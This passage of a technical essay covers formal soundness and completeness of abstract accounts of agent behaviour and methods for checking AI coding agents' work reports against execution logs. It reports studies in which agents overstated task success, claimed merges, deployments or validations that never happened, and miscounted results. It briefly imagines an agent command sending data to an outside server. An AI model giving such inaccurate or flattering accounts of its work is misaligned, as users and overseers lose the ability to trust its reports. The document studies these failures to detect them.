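The failures of shortened theories in automated theorem proving fit the same scheme. Giunchiglia and Walsh call an abstraction *theorem-increasing* if everything provable in the detailed theory stays provable after translation, and *theorem-decreasing* if everything provable in the abstract theory was already provable in the detailed one. Banihashemi and colleagues point out that complete abstractions behave like theorem-increasing ones and sound abstractions like theorem-decreasing ones. The "foreign cars" simplification lost soundness because it kept all the old theorems but added a false one, that European cars are reliable.

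An account can satisfy either condition trivially. A contradictory account counts as complete because it has no models that could lack a partner. A sound account can contain almost nothing. If we delete all the starting facts from the high-level shipment theory (where the shipment is, where it is going, which routes exist), the theory gains models and loses none, so it remains sound, but it can no longer prove that any plan will deliver shipment 123.

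Even an account that is both sound and complete may be of little use, since completeness covers only what the account's vocabulary can express. For example, a theory with no actions and only one fluent, "the weather is bad", could be a sound and complete abstraction of the delivery agent without ever mentioning a shipment. Someone has to check separately that the vocabulary covers what the reader wants to know.

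In model checking, the grouped states often deliberately allow paths that the real system can't follow. If a property holds on every path through the groups, it also holds in the real system. If it doesn't, the software produces a counterexample, a path that breaks the property, and must check whether the real system can follow it. If the path exists only because of the grouping, it is a *spurious counterexample*.

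"Route A, then route B" would be one such false path. If a manager asked whether the agent always avoids route B, the unrepaired high-level theory would yield that plan as a counterexample, and the low-level theory would show it to be a false alarm. The usual remedy in model checking is to split a group of detailed states so that the false path disappears. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes this kind of refinement using a function that maps each detailed state to an abstract one. A finer abstraction divides the existing groups further. In the shipment theory, adding the priority fact removes the false path without any new vocabulary.

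### Which condition for which claim

| Claim the account has to support | What the evaluator should require |
|---|---|
| "This plan will work" | soundness |
| "This can't happen" | soundness, or a one-way simulation that covers everything the system does |
| "This might still happen" | completeness |
| "The agent did this, then that" | a match with the record of that run |
| "The agent could have done something else" | soundness, if the account entails that the alternative was possible; matching traces are too weak |

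For planning, soundness matters most, because the agent can then act on whatever can be proved from the account. A complete but unsound account can still suggest plans, if someone checks each one at the low level. If the account is both sound and complete, a failed search is also informative. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) concerns policies meant to solve a whole family of problems, such as stacking any number of blocks. With a sound and complete abstraction, a policy solves the abstract problem exactly when its translation solves every problem in the family.

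Researchers differ on whether planning needs a match in both directions. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) splits m-bisimulation into two one-way relations, one to define sound abstraction and the other to define complete abstraction. Banihashemi and colleagues accept that such relations give interesting results about plans but find m-bisimulation simpler and more intuitive. They also object that this line of work lets a plan count as a "strong" solution even if some of its runs get stuck. The two-way condition seems the safer default for accounts that people will read, since readers draw conclusions about what an agent can do as well as what it can't.

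A sound account supports a claim such as "the agent can't delete customer records" only if every low-level action belongs to some high-level action. Banihashemi and colleagues have to add this as a separate requirement, because the three clauses of m-bisimulation restrict only what the agent does while it is carrying out the programs in the mapping. In the shipment theory, for example, the agent can ask for a signature whenever the parcel is unloaded, so after a delivery it could ask for the same signature repeatedly. No high-level action describes these repeated requests, but the account is still sound. An AI agent with command-line access has far more room to act outside its mapping.

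An after-the-fact explanation usually needs much less. To support "the agent took route A and then route C", the recorded drives only need to be a run of those two actions under the mapping. The agent's other possible journeys matter only when the explanation includes a reason. For example, "I took route C because route B was closed to this shipment" is a claim about a journey that never happened, and the record of one run can't support it alone.

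### When the agent doesn't control the outcome

So far, only the agent's choices have determined what happens. In most real tasks, the outcome also depends on the environment, such as whether a web page loads or a customer answers the door. It then matters a great deal whether "the agent can do this" means that it can succeed with luck or that it can succeed whatever happens.

*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends the framework by dividing each action into what the agent does and how the environment reacts. Its main example is a driver who has to get from location 11 to location 13 and may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road. Spare tyres are available only at locations 21, 22 and 31. The high-level action is "drive there and try to fix any flat", and it has three possible reactions: no flat, a flat that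 the driver fixes, and a flat with no spare available.

The mapping now needs two programs for each high-level action. One specifies what the agent does at the low level, such as driving and then changing the tyre if it is flat and there is a spare. The other also specifies which high-level reaction the low-level events amount to. The two programs must be consistent, so every outcome the agent's program can reach has to count as some high-level reaction, and every high-level reaction has to come from something the agent's program can do. The same method handles events the agent didn't cause, as in a second example where "route B is closed" stands for any combination of road closures that blocks the route.

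A *weak plan* achieves the goal if the environment reacts favourably. Driving from 11 to 12 and then to 13 is a weak plan, since a flat at 12 would leave the driver stranded. A *strong plan* achieves the goal however the environment reacts. The driver can go through 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares, and then to 13, where a flat no longer matters. The strategy printed in the paper has an error. It only allows driving to places that have a spare, so the driver would wait at 22 forever. It needs an exception for the last stretch to 13.

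If the two models are m-bisimilar and the mapping is consistent in the sense above, every weak plan at the high level has a low-level version that is also a weak plan. Strong plans need an extra condition because m-bisimulation covers only completed runs of each program, and some runs may never complete. Suppose the action "book a flight" stands for reserving a seat and then paying, and the airline sometimes cancels the reservation in between. Every completed run ends with a booking, so an account in which "book a flight" always succeeds could satisfy the three clauses even though the agent can't guarantee a booking.

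Banihashemi and colleagues therefore add the requirement that whenever a high-level action has at least one completed run, the agent has a strategy for completing it, whatever the environment does. It needn't control which outcome it gets. Under that requirement,

$$M_h \models \mathit{AgtCanForce}(\phi, S_0) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; M_l \models \mathit{AgtCanForce}(m(\phi), S_0),$$

where *AgtCanForce* means that the agent has a strategy that makes the condition true against every reaction. So a strong plan in the account guarantees a strong plan underneath. The same holds for many tasks with several stages, such as visiting location 31 and then location 13. The driving example meets an even stricter requirement, that every run of every high-level action eventually completes, so the driver needs no low-level strategy to finish one. The flight-booking example fails both.

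These results assume that the agent can see how the environment has reacted. The driver has to notice the flat tyre to know that it needs changing. A proof that a coding agent "can deploy the fix" under this assumption wouldn't cover a deployment that fails without an error message.

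## Proving the condition and recovering the account from an action log

Soundness is a condition on every model of the low-level theory. There may be infinitely many models, so an evaluator can't compare them with the account one at a time. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that soundness is equivalent to three simpler checks. In each check, a person or a theorem prover tries to show that the low-level theory entails certain statements.

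### The three checks, applied to "deliver"

A low-level situation is a *checkpoint* if the agent can reach it by completing some sequence of high-level actions, possibly an empty one. In the shipment example, the start and the arrival at L2 by route A are checkpoints, but the moment at L1 is not.

Let $\mathit{Pre}_A$ be the precondition of the high-level action $A$. Let $\mathit{Post}_{F,A}$ be the condition that must hold before $A$ for the fluent $F$ to be true after it, according to the successor state axiom for $F$. The account is sound exactly when the low-level theory entails all of the following:

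$$\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & m(\phi)[S_0] \quad\text{for every starting fact } \phi \text{ of the account};\\
\text{possibility:}\quad & m(\mathit{Pre}_A)[s] \equiv \exists s'\,Do(m(A),s,s') \quad\text{for every } A \text{ and every checkpoint } s;\\
\text{effects:}\quad & m(\mathit{Post}_{F,A})[s] \equiv m(F)[s'] \quad\text{for every } F \text{ and every run of } m(A) \text{ from a checkpoint } s \text{ to } s'.
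\end{aligned}$$

In words, the account's starting facts are true after translation, its preconditions hold exactly when the agent can complete the corresponding program, and its rules of change give the right result after every completed run.

The starting facts that matter for *deliver* are that shipment 123 is at the warehouse and its destination is the cafe. The low-level theory contains both, so the account passes the start check. It would fail if someone added the natural-looking fact that shipment 123 is not yet delivered, because this translates to "shipment 123 is not both unloaded and signed for", and the low-level theory contains no starting facts about unloading or signatures.

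*Deliver* passes the possibility check. Its precondition is that the shipment is at its destination, which is also the precondition of *unload*, and unloading makes *getSignature* possible. The agent can therefore complete "unload, then get a signature" exactly when the high-level precondition holds. If a signature also required somebody to be at the cafe, the check would fail, because the account would allow deliveries to an empty cafe. Adding the missing condition to the high-level precondition would fix this.

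For the effects check, suppose the agent has just delivered shipment $x$, and consider any shipment $y$. According to the high-level axiom, $y$ now counts as delivered if $y$ is $x$ or $y$ already counted as delivered. "Delivered" translates to "unloaded and signed for", so we need to know when $y$ is both of these after the two low-level steps. The standard technique is *regression*, which replaces each statement about the situation after an action with an equivalent statement about the situation before it. Going back through *getSignature* and *unload* gives

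$$(y=x \lor \mathit{Unloaded}(y)) \land (y=x \lor \mathit{Signed}(y)) \;\equiv\; y=x \lor (\mathit{Unloaded}(y)\land\mathit{Signed}(y)).$$

The right-hand side is the translation of the high-level axiom, so *deliver* passes for this fluent. It passes for the others too, because unloading and signing don't change locations, destinations, routes or priority. The check would fail if *deliver* also allowed the agent to leave the parcel on the doorstep, because the parcel would count as delivered at the high level but have no signature.

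The high-level precondition of *takeRoute* ignores road closures, although a closed road can stop the low-level agent. The account still passes the possibility check because only one road is closed, every route can avoid it, and no action in the theory closes or opens a road. If every road from L2 to L4 were closed, the account would wrongly allow route C and fail the check.

The proof that these checks are enough builds a high-level model from any low-level one. At each checkpoint, it gives every high-level fluent the truth value that its translation has in the low-level model. The start check guarantees that the new model has the right starting facts, the possibility check that it has the right preconditions, and the effects check that it obeys the successor state axioms. Induction on the number of actions then shows that the two models are m-bisimilar.

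### Letting a computer do the checking

The condition is hard to check automatically because it covers every checkpoint. There can be infinitely many checkpoints, and if a program in the mapping contains a loop, it can be impossible to determine whether the program always finishes. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* describes a tool that avoids both problems by checking a stricter condition. It accepts only loop-free mappings and high-level actions that have a single outcome. It checks every state that satisfies user-supplied constraints, such as "the robot holds at most one block", so it doesn't need to work out which situations are checkpoints. It then passes the resulting statements to Z3, an automatic theorem prover.

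The program verified all seven abstractions in the experiment, taking between 3.5 and 10.2 seconds for each on an ordinary desktop computer. The one about a vehicle that collects goods and delivers them elsewhere took 6.0 seconds. These times are encouraging, but all seven abstractions were sound, so the experiment didn't test whether the program catches unsound ones. A failed check is also ambiguous, because if the user forgets a constraint, the program may reject a sound abstraction over a state that the agent can never reach. Leaving out the constraint that only one road is closed would have this effect in the shipment example.

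For larger theories, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest using general theorem provers, or restricting attention to theories in which only a limited number of facts can be true at once. A large class of properties is decidable for these restricted theories, meaning some procedure always ends with a yes or a no.

### Completeness, and computing an account by forgetting

Once an account has passed the soundness checks, completeness depends only on the starting situation, because the possibility and effects checks already guarantee that matching situations stay matched after every high-level action. Every starting situation the account allows must match some possible low-level one. The original shipment theory fails this test because it leaves the priority of shipment 123 open.

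The evaluator has no such shortcut for an account that is complete but not sound, and has to show that each high-level model has a low-level partner that passes the possibility and effects checks.

One way to obtain a complete account is to compute it from the low-level theory by *forgetting*. To forget a symbol is to replace a theory with a weaker one that no longer mentions the symbol but still entails everything the original entailed about the remaining vocabulary. For a yes-or-no symbol $p$ in a formula $\psi$, the method goes back to George Boole in 1854:

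$$\mathit{forget}(\psi,p) \;=\; \psi[p:=\text{true}] \lor \psi[p:=\text{false}].$$

Write $B$ for bad weather, $E$ for express and $P$ for priority. The low-level starting facts about shipment 123, together with the definition of priority, are

$$\neg B \land E \land (P \equiv (B \lor E)).$$

Setting $B$ to true makes the formula false, and setting it to false leaves $E \land P$. Forgetting $E$ in the same way leaves just $P$, the fact missing from the incomplete shipment theory. The result would still have been $P$ if the low-level theory had specified only that the weather was bad or the shipment was express. Fang and colleagues prove that, in their version of the framework, a sound account is complete exactly when its starting facts are equivalent to the result of this kind of forgetting.

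Forgetting is often hard to compute when a theory can refer to arbitrary objects, so Fang and colleagues look for cases where simple rewriting is enough. Their example is a gripper that removes blocks from a tower. The user supplies a mapping for two high-level properties, whether the gripper is holding something and how many blocks are above a certain block C, and two actions, "pick up the top block above C" and "put down". The method then derives when each action is possible and what it changes. Picking up is possible when the gripper is empty and the count is above zero, and it makes "holding" true and lowers the count by one. Putting down makes "holding" false and leaves the count unchanged.

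The method places six restrictions on the mapping. The most severe requires each high-level action to stand for a single low-level action, possibly with a condition attached. This excludes the shipment mapping, where delivering and taking a route each take two steps. Each action must also have a uniform effect, so it must always make a given condition true, always make it false or never change it, and must always raise a given count by one, always lower it by one or never change it. No two high-level terms may use the same low-level fluent in their definitions. The remaining restrictions require that each definition can be true of something, that the background constraints don't complicate the forgetting, and that the low-level starting facts and preconditions can be written using only the conditions that define high-level terms.

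Four of these restrictions can't be checked from the form of the mapping alone, so someone has to prove that they hold. Fang and colleagues leave the implementation to future work, so there are no run times to report. For now, forgetting is more useful as an exact definition of what a complete account should contain than as a tool for producing one. A person also still has to choose the vocabulary, because the method starts from a finished mapping.

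### One log, two accounts

So far, the evaluator has had an account and wanted to prove it. Often the evaluator has only a log, or a log and a report by the agent that they have no particular reason to trust. They then need to run the mapping backwards, from low-level actions to high-level ones.

The recovered account may not be unique. Banihashemi and colleagues give a minimal example in which the high-level action $A$ stands for "$C$ or $D$" and $B$ stands for "$D$ or $E$". If the log contains only $D$, the agent may have done $A$ or $B$. Suppose "notify the customer" means sending an email or phoning, and "confirm the address" means phoning or searching a map. A log with one phone call fits both "the agent notified the customer" and "the agent confirmed the address".

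If the account is sound, this ambiguity affects only the history. Each high-level condition has a low-level formula, which is either true or false after the phone call, whatever we name the call. The two versions therefore agree on everything the vocabulary can express about the resulting state. The difference could still matter a great deal to a customer who disputes having received a notification.

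Three requirements on the mapping rule out this ambiguity:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A completed run of one high-level action is never a run, or the beginning of a run, of a different one | If "hold a seat" means reserving, "settle a bill" means paying and "book a flight" means reserving and then paying, the log "reserve, pay" fits both one booking and a held seat followed by a settled bill |
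| A completed run can't be extended into a longer run of the same action | If "search" means one or more queries, three queries could be one, two or three searches |
| Every run contains at least one low-level step | If "consider the alternatives" needs no steps, every log fits an account in which the agent considered them, any number of times |

When a mapping meets these requirements, no two different sequences of high-level actions can produce the same log. The proof goes through the log from left to right. The first requirement determines which high-level action came first, and the second determines where it ended. The same reasoning then applies to the rest of the log, and the third requirement rules out extra actions that leave no trace.

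The last row of the table illustrates a problem with agents' reports. Words such as "considered", "reviewed" and "made sure" often don't refer to definite steps. Until someone specifies which steps they require, no one can use a log to show that a claim containing them is false.

### Decoding the two-road log

A log may end in the middle of a high-level action, so Banihashemi and colleagues first define the *largest explained prefix*. This is the longest initial part of the log that some sequence of completed high-level actions could have produced. There is always exactly one, because the empty part always qualifies and two different initial parts of the same log can't have the same length. The *inverse mapping* gives the sequence of high-level actions that produced this part. In symbols, for a log that leads to the situation $S$ in the model $M_l$,

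$$m^{-1}(S)=\alpha \quad\text{means that}\quad M_l \models Do(m(\alpha),\,S_0,\,\mathit{lp}(S)),$$

where $\mathit{lp}(S)$ is the situation at the end of the largest explained prefix.

Take a log with two entries, in which the agent drives shipment 123 along road a from the warehouse to L1, and then along road b from L1 to L2. After the first entry, no high-level action is complete, so the largest explained prefix is empty. The first drive does narrow the possibilities, though. Route B begins with a drive to L3, route C with a drive to L4, and *deliver* with unloading, so only route A fits. The program for route A then allows any road from L1 to the end of the route. The second drive ends at L2, which route A does connect to the warehouse. The whole log is now explained, and the recovered account is

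$$\mathit{takeRoute}(123,\,A,\,\text{warehouse},\,L2).$$

The evaluator can now use the high-level theory to work out where the shipment is and what the agent might do next. The shipment must be at L2. The agent can't deliver it next, because L2 isn't the destination. According to the theory, the agent might take route B or route C, but a complete theory would rule out route B.

The table continues the log until the delivery. Each row adds one entry.

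| New entry in the log | Entries explained | Recovered account | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| road a, warehouse to L1 | 0 of 1 | none yet | first half of route A |
| road b, L1 to L2 | 2 of 2 | took route A | nothing |
| road f, L2 to L4 | 2 of 3 | took route A | first half of route C |
| road g, L4 to the cafe | 4 of 4 | took route A, then route C | nothing |
| unload | 4 of 5 | took route A, then route C | first half of *deliver* |
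| get signature | 6 of 6 | took route A, then route C, then delivered | nothing |

If the agent stops after unloading, the recovered account doesn't include a delivery. A less careful summary might well include one, because the parcel is out of the van and at the cafe.

### Steps that fit nothing, and facts that nobody knows

In the table, every leftover entry is the beginning of a high-level action. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this always holds if everything the agent can do at the low level is part of some sequence of high-level actions, the last of which may be unfinished. Without that guarantee, a single stray step can stop the decoding. For example, suppose the agent delivers shipment 123, asks for the same signature again (which no high-level action covers), and then makes ten more deliveries. Decoding has to start at the beginning of the log and cannot skip steps, so the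 recovered account ends with the first delivery. If the stray step came first, the account would be empty.

The evaluator can deal with this in two ways. One is to relax the guarantee to cover only what the agent's own program would ever do, as Banihashemi and colleagues suggest. That suits a conventional program better than a language model, since it's hard to say in advance what a language model would never do. The other is to extend the vocabulary, for instance with an action called "ask for another signature". The evaluator should examine the stray steps before doing either, because an account written in the original vocabulary can't describe them. If a coding agent's log decodes into "edited the file" and "ran the tests" except for one command that sent data to an outside server, that command is probably what the reader most needs to see.

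Incomplete knowledge can also leave a log with several possible accounts. Suppose "refund" means paying a customer whose order was faulty, and "goodwill gesture" means paying a customer whose order was fine. No payment can be both, so the mapping meets the three requirements for uniqueness. But if the low-level theory doesn't specify whether the order was faulty, a logged payment is a refund in some models and a goodwill gesture in others. Each model gives one account, but we can't tell from the log which model is right. Banihashemi and colleagues propose considering all the possible accounts or adding restrictions that leave only one, but leave the details to future work. A cautious evaluator could report only what all the accounts have in common, in this case that the agent paid the customer.

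An earlier extension of the framework covers agents that gain knowledge by observing their surroundings, and it gives a condition for soundness to hold after each observation. The agent must learn from the low-level steps everything that it learns from the corresponding action in the account. For example, if "checked the tests" implies that the agent now knows whether they passed, the low-level steps must include reading the result, not just starting the tests.

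### What the low-level theory leaves out

All these results compare one written theory with another. Banihashemi and colleagues assume that someone has already described the low level correctly, and a proof of soundness can't detect mistakes in that description. The proof for *takeRoute* relied on the theory having no action that closes a road. If a burst pipe closes the only road from L2 to L4, the proof remains valid as a statement about the theory, but the van can't get through. Someone has to check the low-level theory against the world by observation and testing, as with any other scientific model.

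In a present-day agent built on a language model, tools with well-defined effects are the best candidates for a low-level theory. A refund tool, for example, might require an existing order and an amount no larger than the price, and it might record the refund and reduce the company's balance. These rules translate directly into preconditions and successor state axioms. Tools can also fail or return different results, which the framework for uncertain outcomes can represent as reactions of the environment. In that framework, Banihashemi and colleagues require at least one possible reaction whenever the agent can attempt an action. A theory of the refund tool therefore needs a reaction for every way a call can end, including a refusal by the bank or a timeout.

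A command line is much harder to describe, because one command can start any program on the computer. An exact axiom for "this file exists" would have to cover all of those programs. A coarser theory may still be enough. If the operating system confines the agent to one folder, the theory can assume that any command might change anything in that folder but nothing outside it. This is too vague to prove that the agent fixed a bug, but it can support a proof that the agent can't alter payroll files outside the folder, provided the confinement works.

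The network that chooses the tool calls has no usable theory of this kind. Engineers know its arithmetic exactly, so in principle they could write axioms for every activation. But they would also need a mapping, and nobody knows which formula over billions of numbers corresponds to "prefers the cheaper supplier". Even with a mapping, the possibility and effects checks would have to cover every text the network might receive.

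An evaluator can work around this by leaving the network's choices open. The low-level theory then specifies what each tool call does but not which call comes next, so a proof must cover every choice the network could make. If no available call can delete a customer record, "the agent can't delete customer records" holds whatever text the model generates. "The agent asks a manager before refunding more than $100" depends on which call comes next. The evaluator can still prove it if the refund tool rejects large refunds that lack a manager's approval. If the rule appears only in the model's instructions, the evaluator has to test whether the model follows it.

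## Checking a work report against the execution record

A work report is an agent's statement, during or at the end of a task, of what it did and achieved. Checking one requires the execution record, a mapping for the words in the report, and sometimes a look at the resulting state, but not a proof of soundness. The procedure below largely follows the rules that Yang and colleagues used to label reports from real coding sessions.

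### From a report to checkable claims

The evaluator first splits the report into claims that can be true or false independently. "I fixed the search filter and all tests pass" contains at least two claims, because the tests can pass while the filter stays broken. The evaluator leaves out plans, offers of further help and general remarks about how a tool works, because they are not claims about the work.

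The evaluator then has to identify each claim's object, conditions and state. The object is the file, service or branch the claim is about. The conditions are the circumstances in which the claim is supposed to hold, such as for every kind of input or only for the input in one test. The state is the version or moment the claim describes, which matters because agents keep editing, and an earlier test result may not apply to the current code. The evaluator often has to get these details from the user's request, since the report may contain little more than "Done".

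Next, the evaluator looks for evidence about that object, under those conditions and in that state. A passing test of a different file is not evidence, however thorough the test was. Similarly, if an agent reports that a program works, then edits it twice more and runs it successfully, that run doesn't show that the original report was right.

The evaluator can now label the claim:

- *Supported*: the evidence establishes the claim.
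- *Contradicted*: the evidence shows that the claim is false. One agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed ten.
- *Beyond the evidence*: the claim is stronger than anything the record establishes. Another agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". The line it kept showed that the checker had gone through 236 files and fixed nothing, which is compatible with a long list of errors.
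- *Unresolved*: the records needed to settle the claim are missing.

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the evidence or goes beyond it, although a claim that goes beyond the evidence may turn out to be true. They don't call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test, since the rest of the record may still support it.

### Two reports rewritten as conditions

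Two cases from Yang and colleagues show how much the object and the state matter. Both involve *commits*, which are saved versions of a project's code. The first also involves a *pull request*, a proposal to merge one branch of a project into another. Its *head* is the latest commit on the proposed branch.

In the first case, the pull request came from a contributor's fork, which is the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". The user had asked for a change to that particular pull request, so a reasonable mapping is

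$$\mathit{Done} \;\equiv\; \mathit{Head}(\text{pull request}) = c_{\text{merge}} \;\land\; \mathit{Mergeable}(\text{pull request}),$$

where $c_{\text{merge}}$ is the commit containing the agent's merge. The agent had pushed this commit to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request followed a branch in the fork. Its head never moved, and it still showed conflicts.

In the second case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". This becomes

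$$\mathit{DeployedAndHealthy} \;\equiv\; \mathit{Running}(\text{production}) = c_{\text{fix}} \;\land\; \mathit{Healthy}(\text{production}).$$

The agent had a healthy result, but that result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

| | "Done" | "Deployed and healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the pull request the user named | the live service |
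| Condition | it contains the merge and has no conflicts | it runs the fix and passes its health check |
| State | when the agent reported | when the agent reported |
| What the record establishes | tests passed and a push succeeded, to another branch | an older version was healthy |
| Label | contradicted | contradicted |

The passing tests, the successful push and the healthy service were all real, so an evaluator who searched the record for signs of success would have found plenty in both cases. To find the errors, they needed to know which branch the pull request followed and which commit the health result was for.

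### What agents get wrong

To study false reports, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept only the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the problem, so that the examples would be clear. This left 395 claims. The records had too little information to settle 56 of them, and two of the researchers sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes, with fairly good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

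| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | unfinished work reported as complete (110); behaviour promised under conditions the work doesn't handle (71); an intermediate result treated as proof that the whole thing works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | wrong check results (21); wrong history of actions (13); wrong quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | unsupported causes (25); incorrect rules (17) |
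| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

Some claims belong to more than one group, so the numbers add up to more than 339.

Agents more often overstate the result of real work than invent work they didn't do. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page's search requests still set the limit to 100, so the new default had no effect there. Another agent tested a plugin's start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

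Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the test with the mock client succeeded and that it had not checked start-up in the real program. That version gives the agent credit for the test it ran, and the user can see from it what to try next. It is also much easier to check, because it includes what was tested and under what conditions.

The percentages in the table cover only mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. A wrong explanation of a technical cause may be harder to notice than a page that doesn't load, so the real proportions could be different.

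### How often reports are unfaithful

Yang and colleagues based the 37.24% figure mentioned earlier on a random sample of 500 sessions, not on complaints. They took one report from each session that had one and ended up with 435 reports on actual work. One researcher compared every report with the record up to that point, and another verified the labels. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The total leaves out unresolved claims, so it could be too low. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and company projects may differ.

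In the 286 cases that the researchers could follow from the report to the end of the problem, correcting the false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns, about 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was lower, at 5.57 minutes, because a few long repairs raised the average. These times exclude what users spent reading or thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably about the broken software and not about the report.

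Tang and colleagues studied a much larger collection, 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass to discard those without enough support in the log. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes. Only violations of the developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In 27.56% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, for example when it failed to meet a requirement but reported that it had met it.

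Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. This is weak evidence that agents have become less honest, because inaccurate self-reporting could still have become less frequent per message. The later months also contain more command-line sessions, where inaccurate reporting makes up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either. The data fit better with the idea that agents' coding has improved faster than their reporting.

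*AgentSWE* found a lower rate under a stricter definition. It compared 61 final reports with records of what the agents had done, delivered and learned from feedback, and the records contradicted nine of the reports, or about 15%. It didn't count claims that merely went beyond the evidence. It also didn't count later failures on hidden test cases, because an agent can accurately report that its program passed the visible ones.

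All nine false reports were among the 40 in which the agent said it had completed the task. The execution record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests checking reports of completion first, though 21 reports are too few to show that admissions are always reliable.

In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.5 improved an agent over several rounds, and the benchmark kept the version from round 3, which had the best score. GPT-5.5's final report described safer file-writing and more tolerant input handling, which were in the round 4 code but not in the delivered version. In another run, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated and said that every citation resolved, one round after feedback that there were no matching citations.

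The agents that these coding agents built had the same problem. In 13 of the 33 runs where a coding agent delivered a modified product, the resulting agent reported at least one outcome that was contradicted by its own logs or by the state it left. One agent reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the record showed that it had never applied the change locally.

### Automating the comparison

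Few developers would check every claim in every report by hand, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to follow much the same procedure. The tool receives a report and the record up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each one with the record, using the four categories of false claim as a guide. It returns a verdict on each claim with the relevant evidence, so that a person can check the verdict.

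For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision: share of its flags that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
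| Macro-F1: a combined score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of its flags was wrong. The baseline missed four in ten unfaithful claims. In one report, for example, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline didn't.

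FaithDetector raised one false alarm because it required more evidence than the researchers did. An agent had reported that the command *npm install* created the file *package-lock.json*. The file was missing beforehand, and the command then succeeded in the same folder. The command normally creates that file, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked at the folder afterwards. A developer could reasonably prefer either rule, depending on what would happen if the file were missing.

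The experiment doesn't show why FaithDetector did better. Its advantage may come from the categories, or just from giving a verdict on each claim, which the baseline's instructions didn't require. The detector may also make some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels, and these would be scored as correct.

Earlier attempts to use language models as judges went badly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs of customer-service agents in tau2-bench, a benchmark with a simulated database. A program can check this database to determine whether the agent really changed a booking or issued a refund. Advani calls a run a *false success* when the agent says it completed an action but the task failed.

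Advani tested how well five models could tell false successes from real ones in a balanced sample of the runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the full task specification and the whole conversation. Three of the judges that Advani examined more closely rated runs as more complete when they contained phrases such as "successfully", regardless of what had happened.

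All five judges are now old models, and FaithDetector shows that a newer one can do far better on coding reports. But the two studies used different data and different measures, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the newer model and how much from checking claims one at a time. An evaluator who uses a judge should test it on false reports written in a confident tone before trusting it.

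Advani also tried a much simpler classifier that uses the frequencies of words and word pairs. On tasks absent from its training data, it scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms.

Such a classifier learns which wording tends to go with failure in a particular kind of work, without comparing claims with the record. Its score fell to 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges. Word statistics can help people decide which reports to check, but can't show whether a given report is true.

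### Honest reports of failed tasks

The agent with the to-do items had created the new files correctly and then miscounted the total. Accurate reports of failed work are common too. Advani found 1,730 failed runs in tau2-bench and sorted them by the agent's closing message:

- 616 were false successes.
- 753 were honest failures, in which the agent said it couldn't do something, handed the customer to a person or asked for further confirmation.
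- 361 were ambiguous.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Ranking the models by task success alone would not show this difference, which matters, for example, to a customer waiting for a refund that nobody issued.

False successes also varied by setting, accounting for 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether something worked, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani rightly treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because it rests on one type of task with 15 false successes.

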